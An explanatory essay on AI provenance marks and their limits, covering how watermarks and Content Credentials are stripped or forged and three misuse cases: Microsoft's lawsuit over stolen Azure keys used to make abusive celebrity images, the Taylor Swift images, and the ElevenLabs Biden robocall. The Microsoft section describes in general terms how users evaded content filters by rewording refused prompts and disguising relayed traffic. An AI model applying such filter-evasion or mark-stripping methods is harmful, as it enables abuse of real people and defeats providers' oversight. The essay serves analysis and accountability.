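# When provenance marks trace AI misuse to the provider that tried to prevent it

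## What provenance marks are and what they say about origin

A provenance mark is any sign attached to a digital file that indicates where the file came from. Providers, the companies that run generative AI tools and offer them to users, put these marks on the images, sound, video and sometimes text that their tools produce. The marks are meant to disclose a file's origin. For example, a journalist who receives a photograph of a flood can check whether an image generator made it, and often which provider runs that generator. Providers began marking files voluntarily, but California, the European Union and China now require some form of marking by law.

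Three kinds of mark are in common use: a visible logo, a signed record stored with the file (Content Credentials), and a watermark hidden in the content. Stripping means removing a mark from a file, and forging means putting a provider's mark on a file that its tool did not make. All three kinds can be stripped or forged, though some much more easily than others. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, concluded that none is foolproof.

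### Visible logos

The provider's software draws a name or symbol over the finished picture, usually in a corner. Anyone can read it without a tool, but editing software can remove it. In *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (2023), the post that launched Google's invisible watermark, Gowal and Kohli noted that basic editing crops out a corner mark. Some programs paint over the logo in a video frame by frame. In Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks fake videos, called some of these programs nearly perfect on simple footage. A logo spread across the whole picture is harder to remove but spoils the picture.

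Forging a logo takes even less skill, since anyone can paste one onto authentic footage. For that reason, when the fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2025) found the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, on a viral clip, they did not treat it as proof. They looked for confirmation in Google's image search, which labelled the clip "Made with Google AI". Sometimes the logo is generated as part of the image. In August 2026 OpenAI was advising users who wanted a visible mark on an image to ask for one in the prompt.

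### Content Credentials

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. They are metadata, meaning information attached to a file but not part of the picture itself, and a digital signature protects them.

When an image generator makes a picture, the provider's software writes a set of statements about it, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA (2025) requires two of them. One lists the actions performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited", and includes a field that identifies an AI system as the source. The other contains a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents so that even a slight change to the file gives a different number. The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the provider should hold. An outside certificate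 authority has already issued a certificate tying that key to the provider's name, the same arrangement that lets a browser recognise a bank's website. The software usually stores the signed bundle, called a manifest, inside the image file.

To check a file, a verification website recomputes its hash and compares it with the hash in the manifest. It then tests the signature against the provider's public key and checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. If all three checks pass, the file has not changed since signing and the signer is who the certificate names. C2PA's explainer stresses that validation does not assess whether the recorded statements are true.

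A manifest is easy to remove and is often lost by accident. A screenshot produces a new file with no manifest, and some social media sites discard metadata on upload. The standard's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest online and mark the picture with an invisible watermark that points to the copy.

Forging a signature without the key is impractical, so counterfeiters use other methods. Young and colleagues list signing with a stolen certificate, obtaining a certificate in a misleading name, and pasting the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no credentials. They worry most about signing on personal computers, where the owner controls the machine and can make genuine software sign false statements. Signing in a provider's own data centre is much safer.

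### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI and several other companies also use, is the best documented system in wide use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google trained as a pair. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished image by amounts too small to notice. The decoder scores how strongly any image resembles a marked one. During training, the images pass through crops, filters and compression between the two networks, so the encoder learns to write a signal that the decoder can still find.

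The detector produces a score, and Google has to choose the threshold above which it reports a watermark. Google sets that threshold by running the decoder over images it already knows to be marked or unmarked. Besides showing that an image is marked, the watermark can carry a hidden message, called a payload. The version that Google supplies to partners holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and the payload can distinguish one customer or model from another.

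Other schemes add the mark while the image is being generated. Most image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. In the schemes that *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on, a secret key determines whether each starting noise value is positive or negative. The pattern looks random to anyone without the key. The detector runs the generator backwards from the picture to approximate the starting noise, then uses the key to test for the pattern. Text marks work similarly, except that the key influences the choice between words that would have done equally well. A short answer or a piece of code leaves too few such choices for a reliable mark.

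Heavy cropping or compression can destroy an invisible watermark by accident. Someone can also try to remove it by having a second AI model redraw the picture, or by adding faint noise designed to confuse the decoder. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult. The two broad ways to forge a watermark are to copy the signal from a genuine output and to adjust an unmarked picture until a detector accepts it. The second gets easier when the public can query the detector freely, but a detector that nobody can query is of little use to the public. Google's defences include training the encoder to fit each watermark to its own image, so that a copy should fail on a different one.

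### False positives and false negatives

A detector gives a false positive when it reports the provider's mark on a file that the provider's tool did not make, and a false negative when it misses the mark on a file that the tool did mark. Forging a mark causes false positives and stripping one causes false negatives, but both errors also happen by chance. Raising the detector's threshold makes it wrongly flag fewer files but miss more of the genuine ones.

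Small error rates can still mislead when genuine cases are rare. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, reports that the partner version of SynthID, with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, found 99.72% of watermarks in tests with severe but ordinary alterations. If that detector checked a million images, 1,000 of them marked, it would find about 997 of the marked images but also flag about 999 unmarked ones, so about half of its reports would be wrong. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the level at which Wang and colleagues test their scheme, the number of wrong reports would drop to about one. Google says it uses false-positive rates far below 1% for this reason, and its method lets the detector abstain when the score is unclear.

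Watermarks are much harder to detect in text. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI detected its text watermark in 69.0% of Spanish test passages and 42.2% of Romanian ones, though it could raise the lower rates by strengthening the signal.

These rates describe how often ordinary files resemble marked ones by chance. A low rate gives no protection against forgery, because a forger creates the resemblance deliberately.

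### Four statements about origin

Attribution means concluding that a file came from a particular provider's tool. People also draw other conclusions from marks, and each needs its own evidence.

The broadest claim is that the file was "made with AI", and even this often goes beyond what the mark shows. OpenAI words its results as evidence that one of its tools *processed* a file, because the signal does not show whether the tool generated the whole picture or retouched a corner of a real one. Young and colleagues describe how somebody could exploit this ambiguity by having an AI editor erase a trivial detail from an authentic photograph and attach its accurate mark. A checker that displays only "AI-generated or modified" would then discredit a real event.

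The claim "made with this company's tool" is narrower, and Content Credentials support it well because the certificate contains the company's name. A shared watermark such as SynthID supports it only when the detector also identifies whose version of the signal is present. Even a correct answer can surprise people. A picture from another company's app can carry OpenAI's name, because OpenAI also marks images that other businesses request through its API, which lets outside software use its models.

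A mark could also identify the account that generated the content. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey of the field, distinguish marks that identify the model from marks that embed a user's ID in everything that user generates. Public marks mostly don't identify the user. OpenAI's signals contain no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt, and the core C2PA standard leaves personal identity to optional extensions for privacy reasons. The privacy argument is a good one, but it means the public can learn the company's name and not the name of whoever typed the request.

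None of these marks is evidence that the provider approved the output. The software attaches them automatically, and just as reliably to outputs that the provider's filters should have stopped.

People can easily mistake a sign that a company's tool made an image for a sign that the company approved it. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, part of its documentation for software developers, gives an example result for an image. The check found Content Credentials with the issuer "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", a model called gpt-image, a generation time on the evening of 27 July 2026, and a validation state of "trusted", but no SynthID watermark. Suppose that the image shows a real politician taking an envelope of cash, and that the user got it by disguising the request so that OpenAI's filters missed it. Every entry would still be correct, because "trusted" means that the signer is on a recognised list. But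 a voter who saw the word beside OpenAI's name could reasonably think that OpenAI had vetted the picture, or at least accepted having its name on it. The entries don't identify the user or show that somebody evaded OpenAI's filters. OpenAI's help page warns that a watermark does not settle authorship or legal responsibility, but that warning isn't attached to the picture. A visible logo makes this mistake more likely, because a logo on a cereal box or a newspaper does mean that the company stands behind the product.

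### When no mark turns up

The specimen file, which has Content Credentials but no watermark, also shows that a missing mark is weak evidence. OpenAI says its checker may find nothing in an OpenAI file because the file predates marking, came from a product that does not mark, or was edited or compressed in a way that damaged the signal. A blank result is therefore inconclusive. Google drew a stronger conclusion in 2023, when the first version of SynthID reported that an image without the watermark was unlikely to come from Imagen, Google's image generator.

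Both positions can be defended, but for different files. If a provider marks everything and the mark nearly always survives everyday handling, then finding no mark is fair evidence that an ordinary file did not come from that provider. It is poor evidence when the file's maker had a reason to strip the mark. In either case, the result concerns only the provider whose mark the checker looked for. It does not show whether the file is a camera photograph or the output of a generator that marks nothing, and Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to be unmarked.

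### Who ends up named

A traced output is a harmful file whose surviving mark leads back to the provider. Setting forgeries aside, the number of traced outputs is the number of harmful attempts, times the share that get past the safeguards, times the share of those whose mark survives. Safeguards are the measures a provider uses to stop harmful outputs, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. They lower the first share, while durable marks raise the second.

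Two hypothetical providers each face 10,000 harmful attempts. The first stops 99% of them and marks its output, and its marks survive on 80 of the 100 harmful files it releases. The second stops 10% and marks nothing, so it releases 9,000 harmful files, none of which carry its name. Forgery widens the gap in attributed files, since only a provider with a recognisable mark is worth imitating, and Wang and colleagues point out that the harm of a forgery falls on the model's owner. Careful providers cannot fix this by marking more. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* observes that many other tools have little incentive to adopt marks, and that OpenAI's measures do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources.

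How much this matters depends on how people assign blame. Output-based blame grows with each traced output, whatever the provider did to prevent it, so the careful provider in the example looks worse than the careless one and could look better by letting its marks become fragile. Fault-based blame falls on a provider only if its safeguards were below a reasonable standard, so the 80 traced files might count for little. Marks may also benefit a provider by showing which requests got past its safeguards or by helping it disown a file it never made. To tell which effect prevailed in a particular case, we need to ask whom the mark identified, whether that was correct, who bore the consequences, and whether good safeguards changed the result.

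## Microsoft's lawsuit over harmful images that carried its name

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of people whom it accused of breaking into its image-generation service and using it to make thousands of abusive pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's software had attached Content Credentials to the pictures, so the record stored with each one correctly named Microsoft as the provider of the tool that made it. In one of its claims, Microsoft argued that the defendants had damaged its trademark by making and spreading images that carried its name.

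The case is in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the case, lists it as a trademark suit. At first Microsoft could sue only "Does 1-10", placeholders for people it had not identified, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft sues cybercriminal operation that developed tools to bypass AI safety guardrails* (2025). The fullest account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February, which named four people who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A complaint is one side's accusation, and nearly every fact about this case comes from Microsoft.

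### The stolen keys

The defendants targeted the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. The models included DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. A customer's software identifies itself by sending an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers, with every request. Anyone who copies the key can make requests as that customer, and the customer is billed for them.

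On a Friday afternoon in July 2024, Phillip Misner, who leads Microsoft's AI incident response team, learned that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft described the incident in a feature on its website the following May. Misner's team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and the company widened its response.

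Microsoft has given slightly different accounts of how the group got the keys. In its complaint, Microsoft said it did not know precisely how the defendants had obtained all of them, and alleged systematic theft from several customers. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft's statement naming the defendants, described the keys as exposed credentials that the group had scraped from public sources. In the May feature, the company added that the customers had left them on a public platform. The accounts could all be true if most of the keys were public and a few came from somewhere else. The difference matters for blame, because a customer who accidentally publishes a key has made a mistake that Microsoft had warned against.

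According to Microsoft, the group used the stolen keys to run an image-generation service. It wrote a simple program that let people without technical skill request pictures, and ran a server that passed on the requests so that they resembled a customer's normal traffic. The server also saved the finished images to a computer in Virginia, which Microsoft cited to argue that a Virginia court could hear the case. Some members of the network built the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the buyers made the pictures. Microsoft said the network made thousands of harmful images and that its main activity ran from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. Microsoft believed the group would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced the keys.

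### The safeguards that were in place

Whether Microsoft deserves any blame for the images depends on what it had done to prevent them. It required customers of the Azure OpenAI Service to meet its criteria, give accurate names and contact details, and accept a code of conduct. OpenAI had already removed the most explicit material from DALL·E's training data and tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Microsoft added filters that checked both the written request and the finished output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and graded each at one of four severity levels. By default, the service also rewrote every image request to make it safer, for example when it involved a public figure.

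Microsoft backed up its filters with a monitoring system. Software checked for customers who often made harmful requests, and authorised employees could review flagged material. Microsoft ordinarily kept requests and outputs for up to 30 days to allow this review. When reviewers confirmed a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emailed the customer, usually allowed time for an explanation, and could then suspend the account.

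A stolen key gets around much of this. The thief uses an account that has already passed the checks on who may join the service, and the warning email goes to the real customer, who has done nothing wrong. Suspension still works, but the thief can move to another key. The filters kept running, but users got around them by rewording refused requests and swapping advice until some succeeded. The group's software helped by reporting when the service had refused a request. Microsoft later said it had closed off these methods and strengthened its safeguards.

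Microsoft's own complaint contains material for a case against the company. In it, Microsoft explained that keys were the default way of signing in to most Azure services. It also quoted its own advice that customers running live products should switch to a system based on verified identities, or else monitor and replace their keys regularly. A critic could ask why Microsoft left the weaker method as the default for a tool that can produce sexual images of real people. Microsoft would presumably answer that its agreement made customers responsible for controlling access, and that a key can't protect an account once the customer has left it in public. That seems a fair answer to most of the criticism, though Microsoft did choose the default.

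Microsoft does fairly well under fault-based blame because it had several layers of protection, noticed the abuse in the same month that its detailed account of the fraud begins, and pursued the people responsible. Under output-based blame, it would be to blame for thousands of harmful images.

### What the files recorded

Microsoft described the provenance marks in two short paragraphs of the complaint. In paragraph 95, it stated that the images saved to the group's server included a Content Credentials symbol inserted by the Azure OpenAI Service. The symbol identified the service as the image's generator through a metadata field containing the registered trademark "Microsoft".

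The wording does not distinguish the icon, which a website or viewing program can display, from the signed record, which contains the company's name. A person who came across one of these pictures would have learned Microsoft's name only if the record had survived and somebody had opened it. The record named Microsoft because Microsoft ran the service and its software wrote the record, although OpenAI had built the model. Paragraph 95 mentions no field for the customer whose key the group stole or for the person who requested the picture.

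The original files still had their metadata when they reached the computer in Virginia, but according to paragraph 96, the defendants' system could also remove it and replace it with its own. Microsoft alleged only that the system offered this function, and did not estimate how many images went through it or how many were circulating with the Microsoft record still attached. None of its seven claims treats removing the metadata as a wrong in itself, though some marking laws now do.

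The trademark claim depends on people receiving files that named Microsoft. It therefore doesn't cover images whose provenance marks the group removed before sharing them, since those images would not have drawn attention to the company.

### The trademark claim

Microsoft set out its claim for "false designation of origin" in paragraphs 119 to 126. It alleged that three of the named defendants and five unnamed ones had generated or distributed harmful images whose metadata identified Microsoft as their source. It said this was likely to confuse people about whether the defendants were affiliated with Microsoft, or whether Microsoft had sponsored or approved their actions. It also said that its name was famous, that the images hurt its reputation, and that they were likely to "dilute by tarnishment" the trademark, which means damaging a well-known name by linking it to something unsavoury.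 It asked for whatever damages it could prove at trial.

The metadata on the pictures was a true label, since Microsoft's service had generated them on Microsoft's computers. In an ordinary case of false designation, by contrast, the label is false, as when a counterfeiter sews a famous company's label onto a shoe that the company never made.

Microsoft's lawyers seem to have worded the complaint to avoid this problem. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, covers confusion about a person's affiliation, connection or association with somebody else, and about the origin, sponsorship or approval of goods. Paragraph 121 of the complaint follows this list closely but omits the word "origin". That leaves the argument that a person who sees Microsoft's name in the file may assume that Microsoft allowed the picture, or at least had some relationship with whoever made it.

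Genuine goods can raise the same issue. If a factory makes shoes for a famous brand and sells a rejected batch with the labels still on, the labels correctly show which factory line the shoes came from but mislead buyers into thinking the brand inspected and accepted them. Trademark owners can object to such sales. Microsoft could similarly argue that its filters were its inspection, that the defendants evaded them, and that people would therefore take its name to mean the images had passed a check they should have failed.

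The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a shoe label is supposed to vouch for the shoe, while Content Credentials record only how a file was made. If a court accepted that a provider's name in the metadata implies approval, it would endorse a misreading of Content Credentials. A win for Microsoft on that basis would have done some harm to the system it helped build as a founding member of C2PA, a role it noted in the complaint.

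It is also unclear who was confused, and Microsoft gave no example. Someone who opens a file's metadata probably knows roughly what it is for, and is unlikely to conclude that Microsoft approved a pornographic picture of a celebrity. They are more likely to think that Microsoft's tool made the picture and that Microsoft should have stopped it. That could hurt the company, and it may be unfair given its safeguards. But the first belief is accurate and the second is an opinion, so neither is a mistake about sponsorship.

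Tarnishment avoids this difficulty because a bad association can harm a famous name even when nobody is confused. But the federal rule is aimed at people who use a famous name, or something close to it, as a brand in commerce. These defendants sold access to stolen accounts and had even built a way to remove Microsoft's name from the pictures. Microsoft did not allege that they advertised the pictures as Microsoft products.

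Microsoft had a stronger version of the argument in a later suit over code-signing certificates, which show an operating system such as Windows that it can trust a program. *Computer Crime*, a page on the legal blog Internet Cases, describes the complaint. Microsoft alleged that two defendants set up more than 580 fraudulent accounts to get real certificates from its signing service, then sold them to criminals, who used them to pass off malware as legitimate software. As with the images, Microsoft's own system had issued a technically genuine mark. But the criminals paid for the certificates because people and computers would rely on them as a sign that a program was trustworthy, whereas the mark on the images was useless to the defendants in that case and possibly a danger to them.

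Microsoft has won on false designation before, but that tells us little about this theory because the defendants failed to appear. In Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a federal judge in New York granted Microsoft default judgment on several claims, including false designation. The judge adopted a magistrate judge's recommendation after checking it only for clear error. In a default judgment, the court generally accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts, and no defendant is there to argue that an accurate label cannot deceive.

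### The same metadata as evidence

In the May 2025 feature, Microsoft reported that Content Credentials had "helped investigators establish the origin of many of the discovered images". The lawsuit treated the company's name in the files as an injury and sought compensation for it, even though the name had been useful evidence in the investigation.

The metadata could both embarrass Microsoft and help investigators, as a company's name on a stolen van embarrasses the owner and helps the police find it. But the statement comes from a company that helped create Content Credentials and was promoting them as a safeguard in the same passage. Microsoft did not say how many images "many" was, or how much investigators would have worked out without the metadata. They already knew about the stolen keys, and the service ordinarily kept requests and images for up to 30 days. The metadata was probably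 most useful for pictures found elsewhere, where investigators first needed to establish whether Microsoft's service had made them.

Content Credentials could connect an image to Microsoft, but they did not identify the culprits. Microsoft said it could identify them because of how the group reacted to the lawsuit. After the company seized a website under a court order and the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were and blaming one another. Some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members. One message board user posted a link to what was supposedly a defendant's LinkedIn profile.

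### Damages and outcome

The largest specific sums in the complaint have nothing to do with the trademark. They come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break through technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The copyrighted work in Microsoft's argument is the Azure software, including the code that runs the filters, and the lock is the system of keys. Microsoft made one claim for breaking through the lock and another for supplying others with the means to do it. In each it asked for between $200 and $2,500 per act, for at least 2,500 acts, as an alternative to damages based on its real losses:

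2,500 × $200 = $500,000

2,500 × $2,500 = $6,250,000

Each claim was therefore worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million at the minimum number of acts. If a court awarded both in full, the total would be $1 million to $12.5 million, though the defendants could object that the two claims punish the same conduct twice. Under the copyright claims, each further act of circumvention entitles Microsoft to more money, even though each further harmful image makes the company look worse when blame is based on outputs.

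The trademark claim has no such schedule of damages, so Microsoft would have to prove how much its reputation had suffered because some abusive images had its name in their metadata. The complaint contains no estimate. Collecting any damages would be difficult because the named defendants apparently live in four different places outside the United States. Microsoft said it aimed to stop the defendants, dismantle the operation and deter others.

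It achieved at least part of that early on, when the court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft take over a website the group depended on. The company also began preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad, and withheld the identities of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible prosecutions.

The outcome of the trademark claim is less clear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of the company's cases that runs to June 2026, lists this one as "FizzDogg". The entry covers the court-ordered seizure of the group's domains but mentions no final judgment. The timeline gives later results for some other cases, such as the prison sentences that an Egyptian court imposed in February 2026 on members of a phishing group Microsoft had disrupted in 2024. That makes it more likely that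 Microsoft had no comparable result to announce here, but a company's list of its successes is weaker evidence than a court record. None of Microsoft's public accounts of the case mentions a ruling on whether true metadata can be a false designation of origin. The injunction does not settle the question, because the judge could stop the group's activity on the computer-crime claims alone.

The people in the pictures had the most to lose from the misuse, and Microsoft kept the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading the material further. Use of the keys the group had stolen ran down customers' account balances. Microsoft spent months of staff and lawyers' time on the case, and members of the network posted its lawyers' personal information and photographs online.

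The harm to its reputation that Microsoft put at the centre of its trademark claim is hard to find in the coverage. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) and the SiliconANGLE article both present a company pursuing criminals. Good safeguards probably helped, since Microsoft could show that the defendants had broken through them. But the press was also reporting Microsoft's own account, from its court filing. A provider whose name first appeared on a shocking picture, with no complaint to explain it, could not count on the same treatment.

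### The Taylor Swift images of January 2024

Microsoft had been in roughly that position eleven months before it sued. In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before it disappeared, according to The Verge. The technology news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members made such images of women and recommended tools to one another, including Designer, Microsoft's free image generator.

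404 Media made that connection from what the group's members were telling each other, not from a provenance mark. Their messages are good evidence about the tools they favoured and weaker evidence about how anyone made a particular picture. Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no sign that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but it strengthened its filtering of prompts anyway. A surviving Content Credentials record would have settled whether a picture came from Designer. Without one, neither reporters nor Microsoft could prove whether a given image did, because a missing record proves little.

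Microsoft was still criticized. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked about the images in an NBC interview and called them "alarming and terrible". Designer was open to ordinary users, so Microsoft could not blame stolen keys, and the discussion was about whether its filters were good enough.

A harmful file without a mark can still be linked to its provider, as it was in this episode because the provider's users had talked about the tool. Microsoft had less to say in reply than in the later case, when it could point to stolen keys and a record of the safeguards the group had evaded. But this kind of exposure depends on reporters finding the right chat group, and they are more likely to look for it when the victim is world-famous.

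## The fake Biden robocall and ElevenLabs

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded phone call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. It urged them to skip the primary and "save" their vote for November, although people who vote in the primary can also vote in November. The recording was made with a tool run by ElevenLabs, a startup that sells synthetic and cloned voices. It reached voters with no provenance mark that anyone could check. Within a week, outside analysts had still identified ElevenLabs as the provider, and ElevenLabs had found and suspended the account that made it.

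*Forfeiture Order* (2024), from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, describes the scheme in detail. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words. He had Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, turn the script into speech for $150. Carpenter told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Kramer then hired a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls that Sunday evening.

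The only sign of origin that voters saw was the caller ID, which Kramer had falsified. He chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Confused voters called the number during dinner, and its owner spent the rest of that evening and the next day correcting the message. An innocent person had taken some of the blame before anyone asked which company's tool had produced the voice.

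### How analysts identified the tool

Pindrop, a company that sells software for detecting voice fraud, published its answer four days after the calls. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, by its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), describes the method. Pindrop's software removed silence and noise from the 39-second recording, reduced it to telephone quality and cut it into 155 pieces of a quarter of a second each. A neural network then converted the sound into a "fakeprint", a set of numbers that captures the small flaws speech generators leave behind. Pindrop compared this fakeprint with those of 122 speech generators and put the likelihood at 99% that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components". The qualification matters because a fakeprint might not distinguish between two companies' systems built on the same components.

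Pindrop checked its result with ElevenLabs' own AI Speech Classifier, a free web page that ElevenLabs opened to the public in 2023, which rated Pindrop's cleaned-up recording an 84% match. The classifier estimates from past examples how likely it is that a clip came from ElevenLabs. It uses only the sound rather than a watermark, so it can work on unmarked audio as long as the traits it relies on are still present in the recording.

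Reporters who used the same classifier got a very different answer. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* that the recording they uploaded from the state attorney general's office scored 2%, while Pindrop's version scored 84%. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum had indicated that the classifier needed the original file, but everyone outside the scheme had only recordings of a phone call. PolitiFact tried the attorney general's clip again in March, after Carpenter had confirmed that he used ElevenLabs, and it still scored 2%, or "very unlikely".

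ElevenLabs had advertised that its classifier was over 99% accurate on unaltered audio and over 90% accurate after some kinds of processing, according to a summary of its launch post by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. Those figures were a poor guide to how it would perform on a voice sent over a phone line. A journalist who relied on running the public recording through the classifier would have wrongly cleared ElevenLabs. Pindrop's analysis was much better evidence, but Carpenter's confession put the matter beyond serious doubt.

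### What ElevenLabs had banned

ElevenLabs had already faced a scandal in early 2023, when users of the message board 4chan made clips imitating celebrities' voices, including one that sounded like the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*, the company replied that it could trace any clip to the user who made it and was considering asking users for payment details or full identification. By the time of the robocall, it required users to pay by credit card to clone a voice.

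ElevenLabs' rules allowed clones of politicians only where listeners could clearly tell that they were hearing a parody. The robocall plainly broke that rule. But the rule relied on users to obey it, and nothing in ElevenLabs' system stopped Carpenter from making the president's voice read a script about not voting. Balasubramaniyan suggested that providers should check that a voice's owner has consented to a clone. ElevenLabs had about 40 employees at the time, five of whom worked on moderation. If blame depends on fault, its record looks weaker than Microsoft's, because faking the president's voice in an election year was an easy misuse to foresee.

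ElevenLabs responded quickly. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that the company had traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account. Publicly, ElevenLabs said only that it could not comment on specific incidents. GZERO Media reported that the company changed its policy on impersonating public figures in February. ElevenLabs later banned political campaigning and voter suppression outright. It also introduced a "No-Go" system to block the voices of political figures.

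### Two trails

ElevenLabs' records led to Carpenter, who made the recording. Investigators found Kramer, who planned the scheme, by following the calls through the phone network. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that had put some of them on the network. Lingo named another company, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. Kramer had assured Carpenter that nobody could trace the calls because he had falsified the caller's number.

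The FCC relied on Pindrop's post and an NBC News report to identify the voice tool Carpenter had used. Murphy and colleagues could not determine whether ElevenLabs had given his payment details to the New Hampshire authorities. Carpenter went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. Kramer also said Carpenter had not known what the recording was for. If that is true, the ElevenLabs account belonged to the less culpable of the two men.

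### Who was penalised

The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, which would have been illegal whatever the voice had told voters. It set a base penalty of $1,000 a call, applied it to the 3,000 calls that its staff had verified, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious:

3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19 million. The FCC also proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo under its rules on authenticating caller ID. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

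New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted organising the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the Democratic Party's national committee had not sanctioned the primary, so it was only a straw poll and the voter suppression law did not apply. They also argued that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never gave his name. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

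The League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued Kramer and the three companies that handled the calls. The League dropped its claims against Lingo in March 2025, with no party owing costs or fees. Life and Voice Broadcasting settled two months later and promised measures to prevent similar calls. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against him in November 2025. AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that he was ordered to pay each voter $7,500, or $22,500 in all, and banned nationwide from repeating the conduct. Kramer said he would not pay that sum or the FCC's $6 million. Lingo's $1 million was the only substantial payment anyone had agreed to make.

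ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the civil suit or a target of the FCC's penalties or the criminal charges. The consequences for it were an internal investigation, a policy change and some uncomfortable headlines, in the same week that it announced $80 million of new funding. Nobody in these proceedings had to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable, so the outcome does not show that they were. The carrier paid because it had specific legal duties about the calls it let onto the network.

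### Operation Undercut

ElevenLabs was in the news again ten months later because of the classifier that had missed the public recording of the robocall. *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (November 2024), by the security research company Recorded Future, described a Russian propaganda campaign aimed mainly at weakening Western support for Ukraine. The company found more than 500 social media accounts that posted short videos in the style of news reports. A sample of 400 accounts had posted 1,190 videos with 233 different scripts. Many of the videos had AI-generated narration, in languages including English, German, French and Polish.

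The researchers submitted clips to ElevenLabs' public classifier to find out where the narration came from and got a match, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, relaying a TechCrunch story. Recorded Future concluded that the campaign had very likely used several commercial voice tools, "including ElevenLabs", but named no others. Its discussion of the videos doesn't give scores or the number of clips that matched, so readers cannot tell whether ElevenLabs supplied most of the voices or a few.

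The choice of test largely explains why only one company's name appeared. ElevenLabs' classifier can identify only audio made with ElevenLabs' own models. Suppose that three providers each made 100 of the narrations, and that only one of them published a classifier, which caught 80% of its own clips. Researchers could then attribute 80 clips to that provider and the other 220 to no one. When ElevenLabs launched its classifier, it acknowledged that a "plethora" of audio from other models remained undetected and asked other companies to join in. A provider that publishes a detector lets outsiders trace clips to it, so it will get more than its share of the blame until its competitors do the same.

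The blame in this case was for a campaign whose videos, according to Recorded Future, drew very little engagement and had minimal effect on public opinion. Some of the videos had human narrators with noticeable Russian accents, which suggests that synthetic voices helped the campaign avoid such accents.

The match did not identify who was behind the campaign either. Recorded Future attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, using other evidence. The accounts posted cartoons in the same style as some in the agency's leaked files, kept to Russian office hours and went quiet on Russian holidays. Only ElevenLabs could look up which of its customers had generated the narration.

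### Tracing to a provider and tracing to an account

A detector can trace a clip to a provider by a recognisable trait or a mark, even if the provider knows nothing about its users. Tracing the clip to an account requires records that only the provider holds.

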